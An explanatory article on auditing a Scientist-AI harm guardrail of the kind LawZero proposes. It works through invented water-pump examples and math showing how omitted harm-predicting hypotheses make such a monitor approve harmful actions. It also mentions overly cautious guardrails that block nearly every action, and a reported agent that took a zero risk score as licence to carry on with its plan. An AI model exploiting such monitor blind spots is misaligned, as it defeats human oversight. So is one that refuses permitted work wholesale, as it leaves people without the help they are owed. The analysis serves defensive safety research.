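# Auditing a scientist-AI guardrail for missing hypotheses that would predict harm

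## How a scientist-AI guardrail decides whether to block an action

In AI safety, a guardrail estimates the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A list of forbidden commands can do this job crudely, and so can a human reviewer or a second language model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed using a Scientist AI instead, which explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025, is trying to build one.

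Evidence usually fits more than one explanation, but ordinary training lets a neural network settle on one. If two explanations fit equally well and only one predicts disaster, a network that has settled on the other will be wrongly confident that disaster won't happen. A Scientist AI would consider both. Each explanation is a hypothesis, meaning a possible account of all or part of the world that gives a probability of harm for an action. The guardrail blocks an action when the hypotheses it considers make harm too probable, so it may allow a harmful action if it never considers the hypothesis that predicts the harm.

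### One action, from proposal to verdict

Suppose an AI agent looks after the control computers of a town's water utility, and it proposes to install a vendor's software update on the pumps. Harm means that the town loses safe water. The operators have set the blocking threshold, C, at 3 percent: any estimate above that stops the action. There is one awkward piece of evidence. The update ran for a week on a test pump, the pump restarted once, and nobody knows why. (The case and all its numbers are made up.)

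The guardrail begins by generating hypotheses. Suppose it generates the three in the table below. Each has a prior, its probability before considering the evidence. In the 2025 proposal, the prior favors simpler hypotheses. Each extra bit needed to write a hypothesis down halves its prior, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Each hypothesis also has a likelihood, the probability of seeing that restart if the hypothesis were true. A hypothesis's posterior weight, its probability given the evidence, is its prior times its likelihood, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one.

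| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the restart | Posterior weight | Probability of harm if installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update is sound and the restart was chance | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| The update has an ordinary bug that sometimes stops a pump | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Someone tampered with the update to gain control of the pumps | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The guardrail then averages the predictions, letting each hypothesis count according to its weight:

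estimated harm = Σ (posterior weight of H) × (probability of harm if H is true)

For the pumps this comes to 0.0006 + 0.006 + 0.04, or about 4.7 percent. That is above C, so the update stays off the pumps. Most of the total comes from tampering, which the guardrail rates at only one chance in ten. A system that had gone with the single best explanation would have put the risk at 0.1 percent and waved the update through. Tampering is what one can call a harm-predicting hypothesis, since under it the action's probability of harm exceeds the blocking threshold. (Averaging is not the only way to combine hypotheses; a stricter rule would block on the worst plausible one.)

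### The 2025 proposal

The Scientist AI proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates explanatory theories and assigns them posterior weights. An inference machine uses those weighted theories to compute a probability for any answer to any question. In principle, the inference machine computes the sum above over every possible theory. There are far too many theories to compute that sum exactly, so the plan is to train neural networks to approximate it. One candidate method, the generative flow network, trains a generator to produce theories in proportion to their posterior weight.

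The guardrail would work in three steps. First, the theory generator, which proposes hypotheses, produces plausible interpretations of the safety rule. The inference machine then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them. If that probability is above the threshold, the guardrail rejects the action. The hypotheses therefore concern both how the world works and what the rule means, such as whether a day of boil-water notices counts as losing safe water. The generator can overlook an interpretation of "harm" or a way for a pump to fail.

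*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes a stopgap guardrail, made by fine-tuning an existing language model to generate short explanations. The full version would be trained from scratch, since a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up their drives.

### LawZero's Predictor, Explainer and Guardrail

LawZero's July 2026 design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the work differently and centers on a single neural network, the Predictor. Given a question and some context, the Predictor returns a probability. It is trained toward the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating the prior on a fixed body of data. Software prepares that data by separating what people said from what is true. For example, it records "The vendor said the update is safe" as a fact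 about the vendor and leaves the Predictor to estimate whether the update is safe.

The Explainer is a second trained model, and it is LawZero's version of the theory generator. For a given question it proposes latent statements, that is, statements about things that nobody has observed directly but that might explain the matter. For the pumps, one might be "an outsider had access to the vendor's build server." The Explainer does not settle whether a statement is true. It samples a small set of statements, and the Predictor draws a truth value for each according to its own probabilities and estimates harm in the light of them. The system can repeat this with other sets and average the answers. Written out for K sets, that is roughly:

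estimated harm ≈ (1/K) × Σ (probability of harm given the statements in set k)

The formula no longer includes the posterior weights because the sampling already accounts for them. A statement to which the Predictor assigns a 10 percent probability is true in about a tenth of the draws that include it.

The Guardrail is the Predictor applied to the question of harm. It withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a set amount, α, or more, compared with withholding it. Unlike the plain cut-off C, this rule takes into account the risk of withholding. If leaving the old pump software alone carries a 0.1 percent risk of harm and updating it carries a 4.7 percent risk, the update raises the log-odds by about 3.9, so a Guardrail with α set to 3 would block it. Bengio and colleagues limit this analysis to settings where withholding is the cautious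 choice. If the old software has a security hole, doing nothing is also risky, and they say such cases need separate treatment. Both rules depend on an estimate of the action's harm, so an estimate that is too low weakens either one.

### Choosing what to consider, and judging it

If tampering is left off the list, the two remaining hypotheses keep their priors and likelihoods, their weights rescale to two thirds and one third, and the estimate falls to 0.7 percent. The guardrail then allows the update onto the pumps. The update also passes under the log-odds rule, because the rise is now about 2.0. The guardrail has weighed the hypotheses correctly, but Bayes' rule only distributes belief among the hypotheses it is given, so it cannot recover one that the generator never proposed.

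In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that only the estimator of probabilities has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful, untrusted prover.

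The guardrail allows an action unless the estimated harm is high, so if the generator supplies no hypothesis that predicts harm, the guardrail approves the action. A proof verifier has the opposite default, accepting a claim only when the prover supplies a proof. Comparing the guardrail to a verifier seems right for bad arguments, but it doesn't account for missing ones.

The Predictor does not depend entirely on the Explainer's list, though, because it can also answer a question directly, without latent statements. By the law of total probability, an exact posterior gives the same probability of harm whichever statements one uses to break the question down. A perfect Predictor that considered only whether the update had a bug would still account for the chance of tampering in its estimate. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent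 source of truth.

But real Predictors are imperfect, which is why the design includes an Explainer. According to the paper, their fast answers can be incoherent, and brittle away from the training data. The effect of an omission therefore depends on how much the Predictor misses without the Explainer's help. One feature of the training suggests that it may miss a lot about the very causes the Explainer omits. The Explainer also chooses the latent statements used in training, and the Predictor learns about unobserved causes partly by assigning probabilities to those statements, so it gets no such practice on a cause the Explainer never names. The paper does require training to put a minimum weight on questions about harm, which should help, but this guarantees practice only on the questions, not on the explanations. All of this is inference from the design, and only measurements on a trained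 system could settle it.

LawZero's safety theorem does not close the gap either. It concerns the chance of training a Predictor whose errors line up to permit harm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026), the press release for the paper, lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument does not cover. The paper leaves open whether even the exact posterior, given finite data, would capture the relevant hazards.

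### Never proposed, seldom sampled, wrongly weighted

A harm-predicting hypothesis can fail to count for different reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The generator may be unable to propose the missing hypothesis, perhaps because its language for theories lacks a needed concept or because its training never reached that region of the space of theories. Running such a generator for longer does not help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The searcher can guess from the terrain where mountains might be, but cannot be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

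The generator may also be able to propose the hypothesis but do so too rarely. If tampering comes up in one draw out of fifty, a guardrail that takes ten independent draws will miss it about 82 percent of the time. With a hundred draws, that falls to about 13 percent. Any guardrail that averages over a few samples will have some omissions of this kind, even with a flawless generator. If the generator produced tampering at its proper rate of one in ten, ten draws would still miss it about 35 percent of the time.

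Finally, the guardrail may consider the hypothesis but give it the wrong probability. If it gives tampering 2 percent when the evidence supports 10, its estimate of harm comes to 1.5 percent and it allows the update. This does the same damage as an omission, but it is a different error, because tampering appears in the record, where a reviewer can see it and dispute the number. An omission occurs when the guardrail doesn't consider a plausible hypothesis, either because the generator never proposes it or because it comes up too rarely in the sampling.

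*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an older essay by Bengio, divides the faults slightly differently, into missing hypotheses, spurious hypotheses, and hypotheses with slightly inaccurate probabilities. Spurious hypotheses mostly make the system too cautious. Training errors reveal inaccurate probabilities, and more training can correct them. Missing hypotheses are the serious danger, because sampling from the network does not expose them. In that earlier scheme, one network both generates hypotheses and assigns their probabilities, so it never produces a hypothesis whose probability it sets far too low. When the Explainer and Predictor are separate, failing to generate a hypothesis and giving it too little probability are separate faults. An auditor can then give the Predictor a statement that the Explainer never produced and check what probability it assigns.

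Bengio suggests two remedies. One is to sample from a deliberately more exploratory generator as well as from the current model. The other is to feed in every theory that humans have already written down, so that the AI could miss only what people have missed too. The 2025 proposal keeps the second idea as a partial fix. The 2026 design has a narrower, related rule that when a question involves someone's recorded claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements. So if a security researcher's warning about the vendor is part of the question, the Explainer has to consider "the vendor has been compromised". This rule doesn't cover a danger that nobody has written about. The hypotheses that matter to a guardrail are also often local. Although the literature contains the general idea that attackers tamper with software updates, it is much less likely to contain the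 fact that someone got into this vendor's server last month.

### What an audit of coverage would do

Coverage is the share of relevant hypotheses that the generator proposes. An audit of coverage measures that share, or at least looks for missing hypotheses. For a given action, the auditor runs the generator many times, records its proposals, and compares them with hypotheses from human experts, incident reports, or a different model. The auditor then gives each missing hypothesis to the Predictor by hand and checks whether the estimate of harm crosses the threshold.

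That last check matters because coverage, the share of plausible hypotheses that the generator proposes, can be measured in more than one way. A generator that proposes 98 of 100 plausible accounts of the pump update has 98 percent coverage by simple count. If the two missing accounts are both about tampering, that figure could give auditors false confidence. Decision-weighted coverage weights each hypothesis by the expected loss from the wrong decisions that its omission would cause, so omitting sabotage lowers coverage far more than omitting a minor detail about pump wear. This audit differs from a calibration test, which measures whether events that the Predictor rates as 10 percent likely happen about a tenth of the time.

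As of late 2026 the published design is mostly a specification with proofs. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm, and they leave most of the empirical testing to future work. The sampling methods behind the 2025 proposal had at that point worked only on short theories in particular domains. Fornasiere and colleagues say the system is being built, with each component tested at increasing scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article of November 10, 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will first serve as guardrails on other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. The 2026 paper suggests inspecting samples from the Explainer once it is implemented, to check that the Predictor keeps "someone said so" distinct from "it is so." That check does not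 address whether the samples leave anything out.

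## When an omitted hypothesis changes the decision

Leaving tampering off the list of hypotheses cut the pump update's estimated harm from 4.7 percent to 0.7 percent and reversed the decision. No generator proposes every possible explanation of a software update, but nearly all the explanations it omits would have left the decision unchanged. Some algebra shows which omissions would change it.

### How far an omission lowers the estimate

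Take a guardrail that averages over its hypotheses, as in the pump example. (A rule that blocks on the worst plausible hypothesis reacts to omissions differently.) Let m be the total posterior weight of the omitted hypotheses, and let h be the harm they predict on average, each counted by its weight. The other hypotheses hold the remaining weight, 1 − m, but the guardrail has no record of a gap, so it rescales their weights to add up to one. Call the resulting estimate e. With nothing missing, the estimate would have been:

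full estimate = (1 − m) × e + m × h = e + m × (h − e)

So the full estimate exceeds e by m(h − e). If the guardrail allows the action, e is no higher than the blocking threshold C, and the full estimate reaches C only when

m ≥ (C − e) / (h − e)

For the pumps, e is 0.73 percent, h is 40 percent and C is 3 percent, so the tampering hypothesis needed a weight of about 5.8 percent to change the verdict, and its weight was 10 percent.

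The weight needed depends heavily on how much harm the missing hypotheses predict. For a threshold of 1 percent and an estimate of 0.13 percent, it comes out as follows:

| Harm predicted by the omitted hypotheses (h) | Weight they need to change the verdict (m) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 46% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 0.9% |

The full estimate is a weighted average of e and h, so it can't exceed C unless e or h does. If an omission leads the guardrail to allow an action it should have blocked, at least one of the missing hypotheses must therefore be harm-predicting. Auditors don't need to know e if m × h is already greater than C, because the omission then reverses the verdict on any action the guardrail allows.

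All this assumes that an omitted hypothesis has no effect on the risk estimate. If LawZero's Predictor recovers a share r of the missing risk without the Explainer's help, the shortfall shrinks to (1 − r) × m × (h − e).

### A case where 98 percent coverage fails

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested several guardrails, including one that averages in this way. They call the hypotheses theories. Suppose such a guardrail should be considering three theories about some action, with posterior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The theories put the probability of harm at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.6, and C is 0.01. (These numbers are invented, like those for the pumps.)

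The full estimate is 0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.012 = 0.0133, so the guardrail blocks the action. Without the third theory, the estimate is 0.0013 and the guardrail allows the action, even though the remaining theories hold 98 percent of the posterior weight. The third theory has a weight of 2 percent, and 1.4 percent would have been enough to change the decision. If the theory is omitted, the Predictor would have to recover about 72 percent of the missing risk on its own for the guardrail to still block the action.

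Dropping the second theory instead leaves an estimate of 0.0140, and the guardrail still blocks, even though the second theory has four times the weight of the third. The guardrail also blocks without the first theory, which has nine tenths of the weight, although the estimate is then far too high, at 0.124.

### Weighting hypotheses by the decisions they change

Decision-weighted coverage is meant to identify the omitted hypothesis that changed the decision, which neither a count of hypotheses nor a sum of their weights does. Nobody seems to have published such a measure for a Scientist AI, but its components come from standard decision theory.

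Let c_A be the loss from allowing an action that causes harm, and c_B the loss from blocking an action that would have caused none. If the full estimate is p, the expected loss is p × c_A from allowing the action and (1 − p) × c_B from blocking it. The two are equal when p is c_B / (c_A + c_B), so a guardrail that minimizes expected loss would set C to that value. A threshold of 1 percent therefore suits someone who thinks a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block.

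For one action, the cost of omitting a hypothesis is:

- p × c_A − (1 − p) × c_B, if the omission turns a block into an approval;
- (1 − p) × c_B − p × c_A, if the omission turns an approval into a block;
- zero, if the verdict stays the same.

Multiply each cost by how often the action comes up and add over all the actions the guardrail will face. The total is the hypothesis's decision weight, D(H). Then:

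decision-weighted coverage = (sum of D(H) over the hypotheses proposed) / (sum of D(H) over all the hypotheses that should be considered)

When c_B = 1 and c_A = 99, omitting the third theory increases the expected loss by 1.32 − 0.99 = 0.33. Omitting either of the other two does not increase it.

| Theory omitted | Coverage by count | Coverage by posterior weight | Estimate | Verdict | Decision-weighted coverage |
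|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 10% | 0.124 | Block | 100% |
| Second | 67% | 92% | 0.0140 | Block | 100% |
| Third | 67% | 98% | 0.0013 | Allow | 0% |

For this action, posterior weight ranks the one damaging omission as the mildest.

A weakness of the formula is that it removes hypotheses one at a time. If we split the third theory into ten variants, such as ten routes an attacker could have used to get in, each with a weight of 0.002, dropping any one leaves the estimate at 0.0121. The guardrail still blocks, so every variant gets a decision weight of zero, even though dropping any three would reverse the verdict. An auditor would do better to remove and score each family of related hypotheses as a whole.

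The score is calculated as if p, the full estimate, were correct, but no auditor has the full list of hypotheses. In practice, the auditor has to use the longest list that people and other models can put together, and the quality of that list limits the accuracy of the score.

### The value of information and the value of awareness

Economists and statisticians have long valued information by the decisions it changes. The expected value of information is how much learning something before a decision lowers the expected loss from that decision. Information that could not change the choice has no value, however much it would reduce the decision maker's uncertainty. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), which extends the idea to perception and communication, traces its formal study back at least to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

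Value-of-information analysis normally assumes that the decision maker has a complete list of possibilities but doesn't know which is true. An omitted hypothesis is missing from that list. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defined a separate value of awareness for people who may be unaware of some states of the world, and proved that it and the value of information add up to a constant.

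The three theories roughly illustrate this. A guardrail that omits the third theory allows the action, with an expected loss of 1.32. Adding that theory makes the guardrail block the action, which lowers the expected loss by 0.33, to 0.99. If the guardrail could also learn which theory was true before deciding, the expected loss would fall by another 0.85, to 0.14.

More evidence often can't make up for a missing hypothesis, and it may do damage. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard conditions, free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, a theorem that *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls a cornerstone of decision theory. But Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, showed that information can have negative value for an agent who is unaware of some events, even if the agent has correct beliefs about everything else.

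Galanis's agents go wrong by misreading what their own changes in awareness reveal, but a guardrail can go wrong simply by omitting a hypothesis. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about an update, that it is sound (weight 0.7, harm 0.001) or that it is buggy (weight 0.3, harm 0.05). The estimated harm is 1.6 percent, which exceeds the threshold C of 1 percent, so the guardrail blocks the update. Then the update passes the vendor's tests, which a sound update always does and a buggy one does three times in ten. The estimate falls to 0.7 percent, and the guardrail allows the update. But a tampered update would also have passed, because the attacker would have made sure of it. If the guardrail had included tampering, with a weight of 0.02 and a predicted harm of 0.6, the estimate would have fallen only from 2.7 percent to 2.2 percent, and the update would have stayed blocked.

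Another response is to reserve some weight for missing hypotheses. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who gives each action some chance of turning up something inexplicable, and assigns a value to that discovery without being able to describe it. The action's value is then a weighted average of the known and the unknown, which is the omission formula with guesses in place of m and h. For a guardrail, a flat reserve amounts to a stricter threshold. Setting aside 1 percent of the weight at a predicted harm of 0.6 has the same effect as lowering C from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. In the three-theory case, the guardrail would still allow the action, at an estimate of 0.7 percent, and it would block harmless actions elsewhere. The guardrail can't use a reserve to distinguish a compromised vendor from an honest one unless the reserve depends on the particular action.

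Value-of-information analysis suggests where omissions matter most. According to Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*, perfect information about an accept-or-reject choice is worth most when the two options look equally good, at least among distributions that differ only by a shift. Similarly, in the omission formula, the full estimate rises with e for a given m and h, so the worst wrongful approvals are those of actions that the guardrail only just allowed.

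### Loss-calibrated inference

The closest earlier work to decision-weighted coverage comes from machine learning. Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute, so programs replace them with simpler distributions, usually chosen to resemble the posterior overall. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argued for choosing the replacement by the decision it leads to. They take the action that looks best under the approximation and measure how much its expected loss under the true posterior exceeds that of the best available action. If the approximation is the posterior with some hypotheses removed, and C is at the break-even point, this excess is the cost of omission defined above.

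In the paper's example, the operator of a nuclear plant does not know its temperature. Shutting down has a moderate cost, and running above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior over temperature has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical point, but the operator approximates it with a single bell curve. One standard method, which minimizes a measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, fits the large hump and misses the small one. Reversing the direction of the divergence gives a broader curve that still understates the danger, and both curves lead to the wrong decision. A third curve, chosen to minimize the excess cost of the resulting decision, leads to the right one, though it doesn't capture every feature of the posterior.

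The small hump corresponds to the third theory. Unlike an auditor of a theory generator, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues could plot the true posterior and see what the approximation had lost. They also built an algorithm that alternates between choosing an action and refitting the approximation to account for that action's losses. In small classification experiments, it beat a method that ignored losses, and its advantage was larger when the two kinds of error had unequal losses.

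Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) later extended the idea to neural networks in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, adding a training penalty that depends on the decision maker's utilities. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, left training unchanged and corrected the predictions afterwards. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains forecasting systems on simulated worlds and allows the training target to be good decisions instead of an accurate posterior. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) measures the gap between the utility people expect when they act on a model's predictions and the utility they get. The guardrail without its third theory would show such a gap, because it computes an expected loss of 0.13 from approval, while the full list gives 1.32.

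*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) is the fullest recent treatment. Plummer calls an approximation adequate for a decision if the action it recommends is worse than the best one by at most a chosen tolerance. Much of his theory concerns smooth choices, such as picking a number, where a small error in belief causes a small error in action. He notes that yes-or-no decisions can change abruptly, so only his general definitions apply to a guardrail. One of them measures how much the approximation's probabilities would have to change to correct a bad decision. For a guardrail that has lost its third theory, no change would be enough, because the remaining two predict at most a 0.5 percent chance of harm and no reweighting of them can reach 1 percent.

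Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give a reason not to train the Predictor itself to overstate harm. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and judged them by a standard that counts a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Networks trained with that weighting did worse by this standard than networks trained without it whose predictions the researchers adjusted afterwards. This held at every stage of training and in every run, and a second application, image classification, gave a similar result. The researchers attribute this to heavy weighting pushing all the predictions toward pneumonia, so that telling one X-ray from another does little to reduce the training loss.

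Weighting the posterior by loss would also defeat the purpose of the Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI. According to *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), a loss-weighted posterior is generally a decision rule, not a statement of belief, but Bengio and colleagues require a training objective for the Predictor that only the true posterior minimizes. Losses are better used to choose which hypotheses to look for, because naming a hypothesis doesn't require the Predictor to assign it a high probability.

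### The case for looking first for hypotheses that predict harm

An auditor with limited time has to start somewhere. The argument for starting with missing harm-predicting hypotheses runs like this:

1. An omission can cause a wrongful approval only if the missing hypotheses predict, on average, harm above C.
2. The worst wrongful approvals cost far more than the worst wrongful blocks.
3. A hypothesis can cause a wrongful approval by its absence even if its weight is small, and sampling tends to miss hypotheses with small weights.
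4. People usually notice a wrongful block sooner than a wrongful approval.

So the auditor should look for harm-predicting hypotheses first.

The claim about averages is arithmetic, but the one about losses needs more care because it is easy to count the same asymmetry twice. When the threshold C is set at its break-even point, it already reflects the difference between c_A and c_B. Wrongly allowing an action whose full estimate is half a point above C therefore carries the same expected loss as wrongly blocking one whose full estimate is half a point below. The asymmetry that remains is in how large each error can get. When C is 1 percent, the full estimate can be at most 1 point below C, but up to 99 points above it. With the values used above, a wrongful block therefore carries an expected loss of at most 1, while a wrongful approval can carry one of up to 99. Many wrongful approvals still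 carry small losses. The one in the three-theory case has an expected loss of 0.33, which is less than the loss from blocking a perfectly safe action.

The same formula gives the weight an omitted reassuring hypothesis would need to change the decision. Suppose the guardrail considers only a hypothesis that predicts a 5 percent chance of harm and omits one that predicts 0.1 percent. The omitted hypothesis must hold at least 82 percent of the weight for the omission to cause a wrongful block. A generator that samples in proportion to posterior weight would almost never miss such a hypothesis in ten draws, but it would miss the third theory, with its 2 percent weight, about four times in five. These rates apply only if the generator can propose both hypotheses.

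The claim about noticing is the weakest of the four. Someone whose action the guardrail blocks has a reason to complain and supply the missing explanation, but nobody has such a reason after an approval. An approval may even make people or another machine less careful. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A risk predictor returned a score of zero, along with advice to generate a safer next action. The agent treated the score as confirmation that all the conditions were met and went ahead with its original plan. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Wrongful blocks could also accumulate unnoticed in a system that runs without people.

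### Missing reassurance

The argument may give too little weight to wrongful blocks. Each one causes little loss, but a guardrail might make a great many of them. If a missing hypothesis leads it to block 1,000 routine actions, each with a true risk of 0.1 percent, the expected loss using the values above is about 900, or nine times the loss from one actual harm. An audit that looked only for hypotheses that predict harm would miss this, but the decision weights include it because they count errors in both directions and multiply by frequency.

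There is evidence that overblocking is a problem for guardrails. In the 2024 experiments, Bengio and colleagues found that their most cautious guardrails rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely came to harm or achieved anything. They list limiting this overcaution as an open problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies on what a language model may output, any computable guard that stops every forbidden output must also stop infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. According to the paper, a guardrail that stops everything unsafe can still create risk through what it excludes.

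The cost formula assumes that blocking causes no harm of its own, and that assumption can fail. For old pump software with a security hole, the missing hypothesis might be that attackers are already using the hole, which predicts harm from blocking. An auditor can deal with this by treating "block" as one more action, with its own list of hypotheses and its own estimate of harm. The case for looking first at hypotheses that predict harm still holds, but the search has to include harm from blocking.

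### Disputed costs

The 99-to-1 ratio was an assumption that people will disagree about, and changing it can reverse a comparison. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of gates that decide when a robot may act, rescored its gates with different penalties for unsafe execution. On one test set, a simple gate based only on votes scored slightly better than the paper's own gate when the penalty was 5 (0.110 against 0.115, where lower is better). When the penalty was 100, the simple gate's score was more than twice as high as that of the paper's gate (0.420 against 0.178).

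For a single omission, though, an auditor can report the finding without settling how bad a missed harm is compared with a needless block. The omission changes the verdict exactly when the threshold for blocking lies between the estimates with and without the hypothesis. For the third theory, that range is 0.13 to 1.33 percent, so the omission matters to anyone who thinks a missed harm is between about 74 and 750 times as bad as a needless block. People who put the ratio at 100 or 500 can both accept the finding, while someone who puts it at 50 would allow the action with or without the third theory. For the second theory, the range is only 1.33 to 1.40 percent.

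Calibration research has also moved toward guarantees that hold for many loss functions at once. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) requires estimates of loss to be accurate across a class of loss functions and decision rules. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies a measure of how much people could gain by adjusting a model's predictions before acting on them, under any loss that rewards honest probability estimates.

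Summing decision weights over many different actions is harder to defend. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the expected gain in utility to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The same objection applies to the sum, because it treats a small chance that a town loses its water as interchangeable with many minor delays. Where the worst harms are irreversible, it seems wiser to report them separately.

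### The next action

Omitting a theory may not affect the decision on one action but change it for another. Suppose the second theory describes an ordinary bug and predicts a 0.5 percent chance of harm if the utility installs the update on one pump. The same theory might predict a 30 percent chance if the utility installs it on every pump at once. The theory's weight times 30 percent is 2.4 percent, which is above C by itself, so omitting the theory would reverse the verdict whenever the other theories let the action through.

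Plummer gives a mathematical version. He takes four uncertain quantities that form two pairs, one strongly correlated and one weakly correlated, and compares an approximation that keeps only the strong correlation with one that keeps only the weak one. The first is much closer to the truth overall, with a KL divergence of 0.07 against 0.62. For a decision about the strongly correlated pair, the first causes no loss and the second causes a loss of 0.49. For a decision about the weakly correlated pair, the first causes a loss of 0.12 and the second causes none, even though the first is closer overall.

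Posterior weights also change with new observations. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.5 percent rises to nearly 5 percent after one observation that is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives. If the hypothesis is missing from the list, the observation cannot raise its weight.

Adding up decision weights over many actions answers part of this objection, but only for actions somebody thought to include. For other actions, coverage by posterior weight is still useful. Since h and e are both probabilities, the gap between the full estimate and e can never exceed m, whatever the action. If the generator covers 99.9 percent of the posterior weight, no estimate of harm is off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This guarantee holds even for actions nobody has foreseen, as long as the weights don't change. But it is demanding, because the missing weight has to be smaller than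 C to ensure that omitted hypotheses can't change the decision on an action the guardrail rates as almost perfectly safe. With a threshold of 1 percent, that means covering more than 99 percent of the posterior weight.

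## Average harm and worst plausible harm as blocking rules

A guardrail that averages predictions of harm across its hypotheses can allow an action even when one of them predicts a 60 percent chance of harm, if that hypothesis has little enough weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, July 2025) proposes a stricter rule, which uses the highest prediction of harm from any plausible hypothesis. The paper illustrates this rule with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong whenever that member is in the minority, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it uses the highest prediction of harm, because the correct member's prediction can't exceed it.

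Some of the theories a guardrail considers will be far-fetched, so the blocking rule has to ignore those and act on the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues prove bounds for two ways of doing this, and both depend on the correct theory being among those considered.

### When observations are independent

Proposition 3.3 applies when every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. It uses these symbols:

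- τ is a theory, and τ* is the true one.
- D_t is the first t observations.
- x is the situation together with the proposed action.
- P(τ | D_t) is the posterior weight of τ after those observations.
- P(harm | x, τ, D_t) is the probability of harm that τ predicts.

For each theory, multiply the posterior weight by the predicted harm. Call the theory with the largest product τ_c, the cautious theory. The proposition says that, with probability one, there is some number N such that

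P(harm | x, τ*, D_t) ≤ P(harm | x, τ_c, D_t) for every t ≥ N.

Once the guardrail has seen enough data, the true risk is no higher than the risk under τ_c. The proof assumes a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true theory, whose prior is above zero. A theorem of Doob's then implies that the true theory's weight tends to one, so it eventually outweighs every rival. After that, a rival can have a larger product of weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does.

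In the three-theory example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0004 and 0.012. The third theory is the cautious one, and its predicted harm of 0.6 is far above the blocking threshold C of 0.01. But the proposition doesn't specify how large N is, and a guardrail can't determine from its own data whether it has passed that point.

### The plausible set

Observations usually aren't independent, since what an agent does affects what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption and replaces τ_c with a set of plausible theories. To build the set, list the theories from heaviest to lightest and keep a running total of their weights. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the running total, counting the theory itself. The operator chooses α, which is above 0 and at most 1. (It has nothing to do with the α in LawZero's log-odds rule.)

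| Theory | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 | 0.005 |
| Third | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.6 |

The ratio can only fall as one goes down the list, so the plausible set always runs from the top of the list to some cut-off. If α is 0.01, all three theories are plausible, the highest predicted harm is 0.6, and the guardrail blocks the action. If α is 0.05, the third theory drops out, the highest predicted harm is 0.005, and the guardrail allows the action. The averaging rule blocks the same action because the average predicted harm is 0.0133, so the worst-case rule isn't always stricter.

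Now let P(τ*) be the prior of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the operator will accept. Proposition 4.5 says that if α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every t and every x,

P(harm | x, τ*, D_t) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ, D_t) among the plausible theories.

There is no waiting period here, and the bound holds at all times at once.

### Why alpha has to be so small

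The condition on α accounts for data that happen to be misleading, which can make the true theory look unlikely for a while. The bound fails if the theory drops out of the plausible set during that time.

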